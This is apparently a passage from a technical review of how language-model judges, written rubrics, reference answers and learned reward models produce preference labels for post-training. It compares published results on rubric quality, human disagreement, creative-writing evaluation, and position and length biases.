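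The researchers also used these rubrics to train two small policies, though with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. On BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 77.9 to 82.8 with the rubrics, and to 78.5 when a judge gave preferences without a rubric.

### Training a model to write rubrics

A developer can train the model that writes the rubrics instead of repairing each rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a system of two copies of Qwen3 8B. One writes a rubric from the request, and the other uses it to compare two answers.

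The rubric writer and the judge first learn to imitate existing rubrics and judgements. They then take turns at reinforcement learning on pairs with known preference labels, with one model fixed while the other trains. The judge is rewarded for matching the label and for addressing every criterion. The writer gets a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the correct label and 0 otherwise.

The order of the turns matters because a poor judge can reach the wrong verdict with a sound rubric, and the writer would then be trained on that error. Training the judge first gave an average of 74.8 percent across the judging benchmarks, compared with 72.4 for training the writer first. The same model without this training scored 58.9 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics, and a system trained only by imitation scored 70.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general model, scored 78.5 without the training,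 so the main benefit is that a small judge comes close to a larger one.

One test request describes armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Of two earlier judges trained to reason, one chose an answer about real wars and the other reached no decision. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a "hard rule" that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly. The rubric also kept the reasoning short. Judging 100 examples took 33.5 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for a 7B version of RM-R1, which writes its criteria and a long analysis in one pass.

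For DPO, Xu and colleagues had the policy write two answers per request and kept the pair only if the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. They used the same starting model as Viswanathan and colleagues. Training with Rubric-ARM raised its IFEval score from 77.3 to 80.4, compared with 78.6 for the checklists, and its average on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval from 41.0 to 51.7, compared with 44.1. The checklists did slightly better on InFoBench, with a reported 84.1 against Rubric-ARM's 83.7. Repeating the cycle with new answers from the trained policy raised Rubric-ARM's results to 80.8 on IFEval, 53.4 on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval average, and 85.0 on InFoBench.

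### Judging against a reference answer

A reference answer conveys the standard by example. If the reference for the request about two ocean animals is "Octopus and sea turtle", it indicates that two names are enough, and "Dolphin and shark" should win. If the reference names three animals and describes each, the longer answer looks closer to the standard. The developer still sets the rule about length by choosing the reference, but does not have to write the rule down.

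In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judge prompts with and without a reference answer written by GPT-4o. They used 11 open models as judges and five sets of answer pairs with human labels. A basic prompt without a reference averaged 72.3 percent accuracy. Two earlier prompts that included the reference but gave little guidance on using it averaged 74.0 and 74.8 percent. The researchers' own prompt averaged 79.1 percent. It told the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matched it, and mark down material that went beyond it.

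Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1 to 77.5 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2 to 85.9. GPT-4o gained less than a point over the basic prompt when it used its own references. On one especially difficult set, it scored 85.4 percent without a reference, 86.8 with its own, and 88.4 after people corrected some of the references. A strong judge therefore needs better references than it could write itself.

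The DPO experiment used about 60,000 UltraFeedback requests. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the policies, wrote one reference for each request, for about $40 in total. The policy first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five new answers to each request and judged all ten pairs of answers itself, with the reference in view. The answer with the best average result became the chosen answer, and the one with the worst became the rejected answer.

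| Training | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, ArmoRM labels | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

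Showing the judge the references added 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The policies matched or slightly beat those trained on ArmoRM's labels, without using a learned reward model. But imitation and ordinary DPO account for most of the total improvement, and both tests use GPT-4 models as judges.

The source of the references mattered much more on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. The final Llama policy scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval with references from the weaker GPT-4o mini and 73.1 with DeepSeek-V3's, though most of that difference was already there after the imitation stage. On Arena-Hard the scores were 58.3 and 58.7. Showing the judge the weaker references added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. References were most useful for code and for maths, where a problem usually has one correct result. They helped the Qwen policy less on creative tasks,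 where a good answer can be nothing like the reference, although the Llama policy still gained considerably.

### Does the definition of good only move to another model?

In most of these pipelines, a language model writes the criteria or the reference. One can object that the developer has written nothing about good output and has only moved the unstated definition from the judge to another model. The instructions given to models that write rubrics support this objection. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) prints a typical set, which doesn't explain what makes an answer strong. It only tells the model to identify the task, outline what a strong answer needs, list likely failures, and write four to seven questions that a judge can check.

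The criteria a model writes often differ from those people would write. *RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones, and the best method recovered only 53.8 percent of the human criteria. In one example, the request could not be carried out, and the human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, so the judge accepted an answer that failed the human rubric.

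The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27 percent on 1,147 difficult pairs. Model-written rubrics tended to reward format and length and to neglect unstated requirements such as safety limits, and more computation did not close the gap. Rubrics also varied considerably from model to model, so the choice of rubric writer changes what counts as good output.

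Refinement and training add their own assumptions. Shen and colleagues assume that a stronger model's answer is better, so their method discards any criterion that favours an answer from Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. They warn that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend turning the filter off there. Rubric-ARM learns its standard from the labels in its training data, as a reward model does, and then puts that standard into words.

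However, the objection does not explain all the gains. The same 72B model wrote the checklists and did the judging, yet the checklists turned harmful labels into useful ones. The model could evidently recognise a bad translation but did not check for one until the checklist included a question about it. When a request has explicit constraints, a rubric mainly makes the judge apply standards the user has already stated, so the model has to invent little of the definition of good output.

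With written criteria, a developer who disagrees with a label can also see which criterion or weight produced it and change only that item. But nobody will read 130,000 checklists, so criteria written for each request lack the main advantage of Constitutional AI's principles, which are few enough to read in full.

A practical compromise is for people to write criteria for each kind of request, such as legal summaries or jokes, and for a model to fill in the details. The most successful method in *RubricBench* worked this way, starting from broad criteria that people had selected. *RubricRAG* instead gives the model existing rubrics for similar requests as examples. This brought the model's rubrics closer to human ones and helped judges prefer the better answers, but the rubrics were still not as good as those people wrote.

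## Can written criteria capture what people mean by good?

Written criteria capture much of what people mean by good in ordinary chat, partly because a capable judge's choices already match most common preferences without them. They capture less in creative writing. On three creative writing tests from 2025, prompted judges ranged from worse than guessing to about 73 percent correct, and the best models trained on preference labels beat them on all three.

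Comparisons between human-written and model-written rubrics assume that a person can write down the right criteria. This assumption can be wrong for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why the judge prompt fails | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The author has not worked out what they want | The author grades the same answers again later and changes many of the grades |
| The author recognises a good answer but cannot describe one | The author's grades stay the same, and a judge predicts them better from graded examples than from the written criteria |
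| People disagree | Each person grades consistently, but their grades differ from one another's |
| The judge applies clear text differently | Another person reproduces the author's grades from the written criteria alone, and the judge does not |

Most published agreement figures cannot separate these cases, because they record only whether a judge's label matched a person's.

### Criteria that change during grading

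In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who use language models at work try to write down their criteria for good output. A model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the participants had to decide which outputs were good. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and then picks the automatic checks that best match those grades.

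The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns.

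One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A developer who measured only consistency would not have noticed that the participant had changed their mind, and the labels would still have reflected a rule the participant no longer believed in.

Every participant also had a rule against hashtags in the output, but not all of them meant the same thing by it. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hashtag character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant worked out their own reading of the rule only after grading several outputs.

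This was a small study of one task, and it did not measure how many labels would have changed. But correct name extraction is much easier to define than a helpful answer or a good story, so people who write criteria for those probably revise them at least as much. One participant suggested that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Even that would not settle the criteria permanently, because they depend partly on the faults people have seen. A policy that has learned to avoid old faults may produce new ones that the judge prompt does not cover.

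### Recovering principles from people's choices

Someone who cannot describe a good answer can usually still choose between two. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use such choices to write the criteria. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces labels, and this method starts with labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

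$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here $c$ is a list of at most $n$ principles, $p_o$ stands for the original labels, and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a judge model $M$ gives when it follows the list. The search works as follows:

1. A language model sees a pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
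2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
4. The program drops principles that do not help to reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10 percent of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval data, in which four people had labelled each pair. They drew principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. With the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well using the recovered principles as using a standard judge prompt. This shows little about the principles, because GPT-4o's judgments already matched most of these preferences.

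The researchers therefore reversed every label and ran the method again. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels when given the standard prompt and 66 percent when given the recovered principles. With all 648 pairs, the figures were 34 and 61 percent, so a short written list can reverse a judge's preferences.

The principles still did worse than reversing GPT-4o's original verdicts would have. A judge that matches 27 percent of reversed labels matches about 73 percent of the originals, so reversing its verdicts would have scored about 73 percent instead of 66. In the larger test, reversing them would have scored about 66 percent instead of 61. Either the principles omitted something that GPT-4o had been taking into account, or GPT-4o did not fully set aside its own preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance because it failed to apply the same principles, which GPT-4o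 could follow.

Few people would think to write down some of the recovered principles. Preferring the answer with a numbered list applied to about 12 percent of the AlpacaEval pairs and matched 73 percent of the labels on those pairs. In data from Chatbot Arena, preferring the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 percent of the labels to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues warn that such a match does not show what the labellers had in mind, and that quite different lists of principles can explain the same labels equally well. But a developer can delete an unwanted principle from the list before using the list to label new pairs, while removing an unwanted preference from the parameters of a learned reward model is much harder.

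In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of six methods for producing a general rubric, five of which start from preference pairs. For each of four data sets, they used 1,000 pairs to extract the rubric and 3,000 others to test judges that used it. Their own method first looked for criteria on which the two answers in a pair often differed. Some of these were useless: answers often differ in brevity, for example, but the shorter one may win only about half the time. Keeping only the criteria on which the chosen answer usually scored higher raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for the best of the other methods.

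So nearly a third of the labels did not follow from any of these rubrics. Some of those labels came from GPT-4, which labeled UltraFeedback, one of the four data sets. Some of the human labels may reflect preferences that the rubrics did not express, and others may be impossible for any judge to predict because people disagree.

### What disagreement between people limits

In the tests on Reddit summaries described earlier, two people agreed on 65 to 87 percent of pairs, depending on how close the summaries were in quality. A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so these figures are not the highest score a judge can reach.

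If a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer in a pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $\max(p,\, 1-p)$, which is never lower. For example, if 85 percent of people prefer the same answer, two people agree about 75 percent of the time, while the judge agrees with a random person 85 percent of the time.

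The limit also depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs. If people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, two people again agree 75 percent of the time, but now no judge can agree with people more than 75 percent of the time. The same calculation gives a range of limits for other rates of agreement between people.

| Agreement between two people | Highest possible agreement between a judge and one person |
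|---|---|
| 65% | 65 to 77% |
| 75% | 75 to 85% |
| 87% | 87 to 93% |

GPT-4's 67 percent agreement with people on the closest summaries may therefore have been near the highest rate possible or ten points below it. A developer can find out only by collecting several labels for each pair to see which pairs people disagree on.

None of this limits how well a judge can match the majority preference when there is a clear one, nor does it limit a developer who has their own definition of good. A company that wants short answers can ask for them even if half the public prefers long ones.

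Some disagreement comes from lasting differences between groups. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of people born in different regions, using PRISM, a data set with preferences from 1,396 people around the world. Earlier analysis had shown that each group's ratings of certain models departed from the average. The principles recovered from one group favoured concise answers, while those from the other often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each list predicted its own group's labels better than the other group's. The researchers had only 30 pairs from one group and 80 from the other, too few to hold some back for testing, so the result is only an illustration. Still, better wording would not make one prompt satisfy both groups, so the developer would have to choose between them or write two prompts.

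People can also use the same word without sharing a standard. "AI slop" is a common complaint about machine-written text, and *SlopBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people labelled texts as slop or not. Cohen's kappa between pairs of labellers ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so some pairs agreed less often than expected by chance. A statistic less affected by one label being much more common gave 0.12 to 0.42. A judge told to "avoid slop" would therefore have no settled standard to apply. *SlopBench* covers only patterns that a program can count, such as repeated or inflated phrasing, which makes the criterion clear but leaves out whatever else readers dislike.

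### Principles that conflict

People who accept the same principles can disagree about which matters most. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks a model for advice. The relevant principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. One answer sends the user to a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another recommends a doctor in a reassuring tone. A third tells the user that they are certainly healthy and need to relax. A labeller could choose the third answer if they put reducing anxiety before accuracy, but not if they put accuracy first.

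The researchers call this freedom alignment discretion and compare it with a court judge's discretion. A legal rule either applies or does not, whereas principles must be weighed against each other. But courts explain their decisions, and precedents develop slowly enough for others to review and correct them. A preference label comes without reasons, and training can spread its effects over millions of conversations.

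Buyl and colleagues measure discretion by asking which answer each principle favours on its own and comparing the results with the labeller's overall choice. When the principles conflict, the choices show which ones the labeller puts first. A choice is arbitrary by the standard of those principles if they agree on one answer and the labeller picks the other. The researchers found that labellers had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily in two safety data sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

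Reward models trained on human labels came close to the labellers' priorities. Three general models of the time, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed considerably from those priorities. This fits the idea that labels contain information about priorities that a plain list of principles leaves out. It doesn't show that this information can't be written down, because a developer can add a rule about which principle comes first. Such a rule settles the conflicts its author foresaw, leaving the judge to decide the others.

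### One prompt, four judges

Giving several models the same prompt is a clearer test of the judge itself. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to compare answers to scientific questions. The prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations" as criteria. The models compared 12,249 pairs that researchers in the relevant fields had already voted on, and saw each pair in both orders.

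They then estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning while the other features stayed the same. One standard deviation more citations lowered the chance by 3.5 percentage points for the human voters, 12.8 points for Skywork, a model trained to compare answers, and 2.1 points for Llama. It had no clear effect for Gemma or Qwen. All four models favoured answers that drew on more varied sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the human voters.

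The models may have differed from the human voters partly because the voters could open the cited papers and the models could not, or because the votes came from an earlier project with its own procedure. But the four models had the same text and the same answers, so the differences between them must come from the models themselves. "Appropriate" is vague enough to allow all four models' readings. Asking the models to reason step by step left at least 84 percent of their verdicts unchanged.

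A developer who knows that three citations are enough can replace "appropriate" with that number, which an author who has not decided cannot yet do. If the judge still gets it wrong, the developer needs a different judge.

### Creative writing as the hard case

Stories and poems raise all four problems. Writers often cannot say what makes a passage good, readers disagree, and the judge can interpret words such as "original" in many ways. The three tests from 2025 differ most in where their labels come from.

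In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length so that annotators would judge only the quality of the writing. Eleven annotators received eight hours of training and scored the texts from 0 to 3, with three annotators for each pair. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the three preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

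*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs human-written stories from a Reddit forum and uses readers' votes to decide which story in each pair is better. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and the training set has another 43,827.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five existing data sets into a Writing Quality Benchmark with 4,729 pairs of texts. Experts had labelled four of the sets, and the public had voted on the fifth. Each pair contains two AI texts, two human texts, or one of each.

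The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Test | Prompted chat models | Prompted reasoning models | Trained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench, English pairs | Doubao 1.5 Pro 68.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7, Claude 4 Opus 61.0, o3 48.1 | 46.8 to 81.8 |
| LitBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.1, GPT-4.1 70.2 | DeepSeek-R1 71.0, o4-mini 70.0 | 78, or 72 with written reasoning |
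| Writing Quality Benchmark | GPT-4o 40.9 | o3 64.3, o1 51.7, DeepSeek-R1 46.0 | 74.3 for the researchers' own model, 60.5 for Skywork |

#### Trained annotators

Ying and colleagues report that 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9 percent over both languages, which they describe as no better than chance. But individual judges ranged from 46.4 to 68.7 percent on the English pairs. With 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would rarely score more than three points from 50, so the best judges' choices clearly reflected some of the annotators' taste.

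The top score of 81.8 percent comes from one model, a 7B version of RM-R1, on the English pairs alone, although the paper's abstract gives it as the result for reward models that reason before they decide. Two other versions of RM-R1 scored 56.8 and 62.5 percent on the same pairs. Four reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7 percent over both languages. That average may contain a mistake, since the paper lists almost identical English results for two very different models.

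Most judges did much better on some genres than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0 percent of the English poetry pairs and 34.8 percent of the script pairs. Each of these genres has only 20 to 40 pairs, so chance could explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large for chance to explain all of it.

#### Reddit votes

Training examples reflect people's taste along with anything else that affected their choices, so Fein and colleagues had to clean their labels. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. Even then, the longer story won 65 percent of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Small reward models trained on much larger sets without these steps stopped improving at about 65 or 70 percent, depending on which steps were missing. One of them strongly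 preferred longer stories.

The researchers wrote six judge prompts by hand and chose the best one for each model family. One listed imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight as criteria. Another gave no criteria, and three asked the judge to predict which story Reddit users would prefer. Automatic prompt optimisers made the results worse. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73.1 percent of the time, while trained models reached 78 percent.

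That lead looked less impressive on new stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts and used their best reward model to pick the best and worst story for each. People preferred the story ranked best 57 percent of the time and the one ranked worst 41 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. Some of what the reward model had learned therefore applied to readers outside Reddit, but much of it did not.

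#### Expert writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them. The model learned to prefer the edited version and to predict a quality score for each. It reached 74.3 percent on the benchmark, compared with 64.3 percent for o3 and 40.9 percent for GPT-4o.

Much of the difference comes from one of the five data sets, Synthetic Mirror, which pairs human writing with AI writing. GPT-4o chose correctly in only 7.5 percent of those pairs, so it nearly always preferred the AI text. The trained model was right 99.8 percent of the time, but a model could score about that well just by telling AI text from human text. A commercial AI detector, which does not assess quality, scored 100 percent. On the other four sets, the trained model averages 67.9 percent, o3 63.5 and GPT-4o 49.3. Excluding Synthetic Mirror therefore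 cuts the trained model's lead over o3 from 10 points to about 4.

The paper also describes a language model that compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own passage on the same scene. The model chose its own and praised its clarity, emotional depth, imagery and flow. A human editor might use the same four criteria and reach the opposite conclusion, so adding them to a judge prompt would not help.

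Expert labels do not represent everyone either. On the public votes, the trained model scored 51.0 percent, and no model reached 60 percent. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) applied the same reward model to texts that people had labeled as slop or not. Its scores correlated with those labels at only 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for a second collection.

Experts also differ among themselves. Nine professional writers ranked new texts that the reward model had scored. When two scores were within half a point on the model's ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55 percent of the time. When the scores differed by more than three points, the writer preferred it 80 percent of the time. Even a judge that has learned from experts can thus label pairs with a large gap in quality much more reliably than close ones.

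### Does reasoning help with taste?

Reasoning helped much less consistently here than it does with maths or explicit instructions. On WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. The comparison is loose because they classed DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason, as standard models. On LitBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored one point above DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning.

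Training a judge to write out its reasoning helped in one experiment and hurt in another. In the one where it hurt, Fein and colleagues trained one judge to output only a letter and another to first write an explanation in imitation of GPT-4.1. The letter-only judge was right 78 percent of the time, and the judge that wrote explanations was right 72 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was itself right only about 70 percent of the time on this test, so the judge may have learned some of its mistakes. Verdicts were more often right when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features made little difference.

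Chakrabarty and colleagues got a better result with a 70B Llama model. Two professional writers each wrote reasons for their preferences, quoting from the texts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used five of these as examples to explain the rest of the training data. Llama scored 57.6 percent when it learned from the labels alone and 67.3 percent when it also learned to write the reasons. These reasons explained labels that were already known and followed the example of skilled writers, which may matter more than whether the judge reasons at all.

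### Better prompts or more examples?

One possible reading of these results is that the gap between prompted judges and people will close as models and prompts improve. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, o3 scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o with no training on expert labels. It matched or beat the trained model on three of the five sets but was far behind on the other two. All the prompted judges in these tests are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

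The prompts could also have been better. Ying and colleagues asked their judges to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, while the human annotators had detailed guidelines for each genre. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) has since included 263 of these pairs in a test of judges, so later models can be compared on the same labels.

The other view is that examples carry information that written criteria leave out. The human annotators had detailed guidelines, but they still practised on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements before their scores counted. If experienced readers need that much practice to apply a rubric as intended, a judge probably cannot get everything from the rubric either. Adding five examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its score on the Writing Quality Benchmark from 40.9 to 54.3 percent. More examples in the prompt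 brought no further gain, but a much smaller model trained on 1,000 edited paragraphs scored 74.3 percent.

The better approach depends partly on how many labelled examples a developer has. Findeis and colleagues found that, with only 65 labelled pairs, a judge using recovered principles did better than a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. With 43,827 pairs, LitBench's reward models beat every prompted judge. A list of principles works well with few labels because the judge can already interpret the words, while a reward model needs many labels but can learn regularities that nobody has named. The judge may already encode some of these regularities without using them in its verdicts.

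For creative writing, the evidence so far favours examples over written criteria, though the headline figures overstate the advantage. A decisive experiment would use one current model and one set of texts with several labels each, and compare the model's accuracy with the full annotation guidelines, with the guidelines and the practice examples, and after training on thousands of labels. If the guidelines alone brought the model close to the limit set by human disagreement, the earlier gap would have come from weak models and prompts with too little detail. If only training brought it that close, the criteria would be missing something that the examples contain.

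## How do position, length and style distort the labels?

A judge prompt can leave out something people care about, and the judge can also respond to things nobody asked it to count, such as which answer comes first. Position bias is the easiest distortion to handle, because running the judge in both orders exposes it, and the newest general-purpose judges show little of it. Length and style biases are harder to handle, because a longer or better-organised answer is sometimes the better one, and swapping the order doesn't expose these biases.

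In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described position bias, length bias and self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. The judges they tested are long out of date, but later studies still measure all three biases, along with newer ones such as favouring bold headings or penalising an angry tone.

### The swap test

The swap test runs the judge twice on the same pair, with the answers in opposite orders. A simple model of a judge shows what the test can reveal and what it costs. Let $q$ be the log-odds by which the judge favours answer A on its merits, and let $b$ be the log-odds that the first slot adds to whichever answer stands there. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the function $\sigma$ from the DPO loss turns them back into a probability:

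$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(q + b) \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(q - b)$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1.0. The judge then picks A 82 percent of the time when A stands first and 38 percent of the time when it stands second. Without position bias, it would pick A 62 percent of the time in either order. If the two runs are independent, they can end in four ways:

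| Winner with A first | Winner with A second | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 31% |
| B | B | 11% |
| A | B | 51% |
| B | A | 7% |

A developer who keeps only the pairs judged alike in both orders keeps the first two rows, or 42 percent, and discards 58 percent. A is the chosen answer in 73 percent of the kept pairs. Position bias does not affect this last figure, because the odds of two wins for A against two wins for B are $e^{q+b} \times e^{q-b} = e^{2q}$, and $b$ cancels out. An unbiased judge would also choose A in 73 percent of the kept pairs, but only 47 percent of pairs would be discarded. In this model, position bias increases the number of discarded pairs but does not make the kept labels worse.

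The conflicting verdicts also show that the judge favors the first slot. It chose whichever answer came first both times in 51 percent of cases, and whichever came second both times in 7 percent. The number of conflicts alone would not reveal this bias, because a judge that is unsure also contradicts itself.

Real runs are not fully independent. If the judge always outputs its most likely verdict, it will pick the first answer in both orders every time it sees this pair, and the developer will discard the pair. Filtering therefore removes close pairs first and keeps those where the difference in quality is larger than the effect of position.

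### Discarding, ties and averaging

When the two verdicts conflict, the developer can discard the pair, record a tie or average the two results. In standard DPO, recording a tie has the same effect as discarding the pair. The variant that accepts ties would treat the two answers as equally good, although the judge in the example leans towards A.

Averaging the results from the two orders keeps the pair in the data and preserves the judge's slight preference. In the example, A's average probability is (0.82 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.60, so A becomes the chosen answer. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a log-odds of 0.5, which is exactly the judge's preference without the effect of position. But the program needs a probability or a fine-grained score from each run. A judge that reasons first usually ends up almost certain of its verdict, so averaging one win and one loss gives about 50 percent, which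 is a tie again. The program would need several runs in each order to recover the slight preference.

A developer who can run the judge only once per pair can at least randomize the order of the answers. In the example, a single run would then pick A 60 percent of the time, close to an unbiased judge's 62 percent. Individual labels are still noisy, but the errors no longer favour one kind of answer, as they would if the pipeline always put, say, the stronger model's answer first.

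The choice depends on how easily the developer can get more pairs. Discarding gives cleaner labels and suits a pipeline that can easily sample new answers. Averaging suits a small collection of requests in a narrow field, where every pair is needed, but it keeps the close pairs, on which the judge is most often wrong.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) measured the effect of averaging on 50 open-weight judges and eight human-labelled sets of pairs. Average accuracy rose from 57.7 to 62.5 percent, and accuracy improved on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, averaging made the verdicts worse because the position bias had partly masked a length bias.

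### Position bias in current judges

A verdict can change by chance when the order of the responses is swapped, so a good measurement subtracts the changes that occur when the judge receives the same prompt again. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) made this correction for two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The correction matters because two of the 2026 judges changed about 9 percent of their verdicts on the test's everyday requests even when the prompt stayed the same.

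On 439 pairs from DPO data sets, swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges. It changed far more for the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 37 for one and 21 for the other. All the judges were prompted to ignore the order of the answers, and they wrote a short explanation before the verdict.

Position bias can come back with a cheaper judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. These models cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges, and their probabilities are easy to average. But all eight had a position bias, which reached 24 verdicts in 100 for one of them. Two were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had almost no position bias when used as a judge itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra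 training, the new format or the missing explanation brought the bias back. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removed it, doubled the cost, and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

### Length as a bias and as evidence

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as a difference between two accuracies:

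$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer longer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer shorter}}$$

A judge's overall accuracy can hide or exaggerate its length bias, depending on the pairs in the test set. Suppose a judge is right on 85 percent of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and on 60 percent of those where they preferred the shorter one, a length bias of 25 points. If people preferred the longer answer in 70 percent of the test set, the judge's overall accuracy is 77.5 percent. If they preferred the shorter answer in 70 percent, the same judge scores 67.5 percent.

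The definition treats the human labels as correct and does not separate length from content. Suppose one answer to the request for two ocean animals reads "Dolphin and shark" and another reads "There are many animals that live in the ocean, and two of them are the dolphin and the shark." The second has more words but no more information, so preferring it is length bias. If the longer answer adds that a shark is a fish and a dolphin is a mammal, a judge could prefer it because the detail is useful. Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that ignored length altogether would sometimes ignore evidence of quality.

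Zou and colleagues tried to separate informativeness from length in judges that compare answers to questions about images. They had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People preferred that answer in about 68 percent of the pairs, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, relied on informativeness too much. It was right on 85.3 percent of the pairs where the more informative answer was better and on only 26.3 percent of the others, a gap of 59 points. Its length bias on the same pairs was 32.9 points. When the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap shrank to 44.6 points, so most of the judge's bias toward informative answers was not due to length.

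This problem is worse for image questions than for ordinary text. GPT-4o lost only one point of accuracy when the researchers removed the image, so it was mostly comparing how the answers read. A judge of text has everything it needs in the prompt, but it can still credit a confident detail without checking it.

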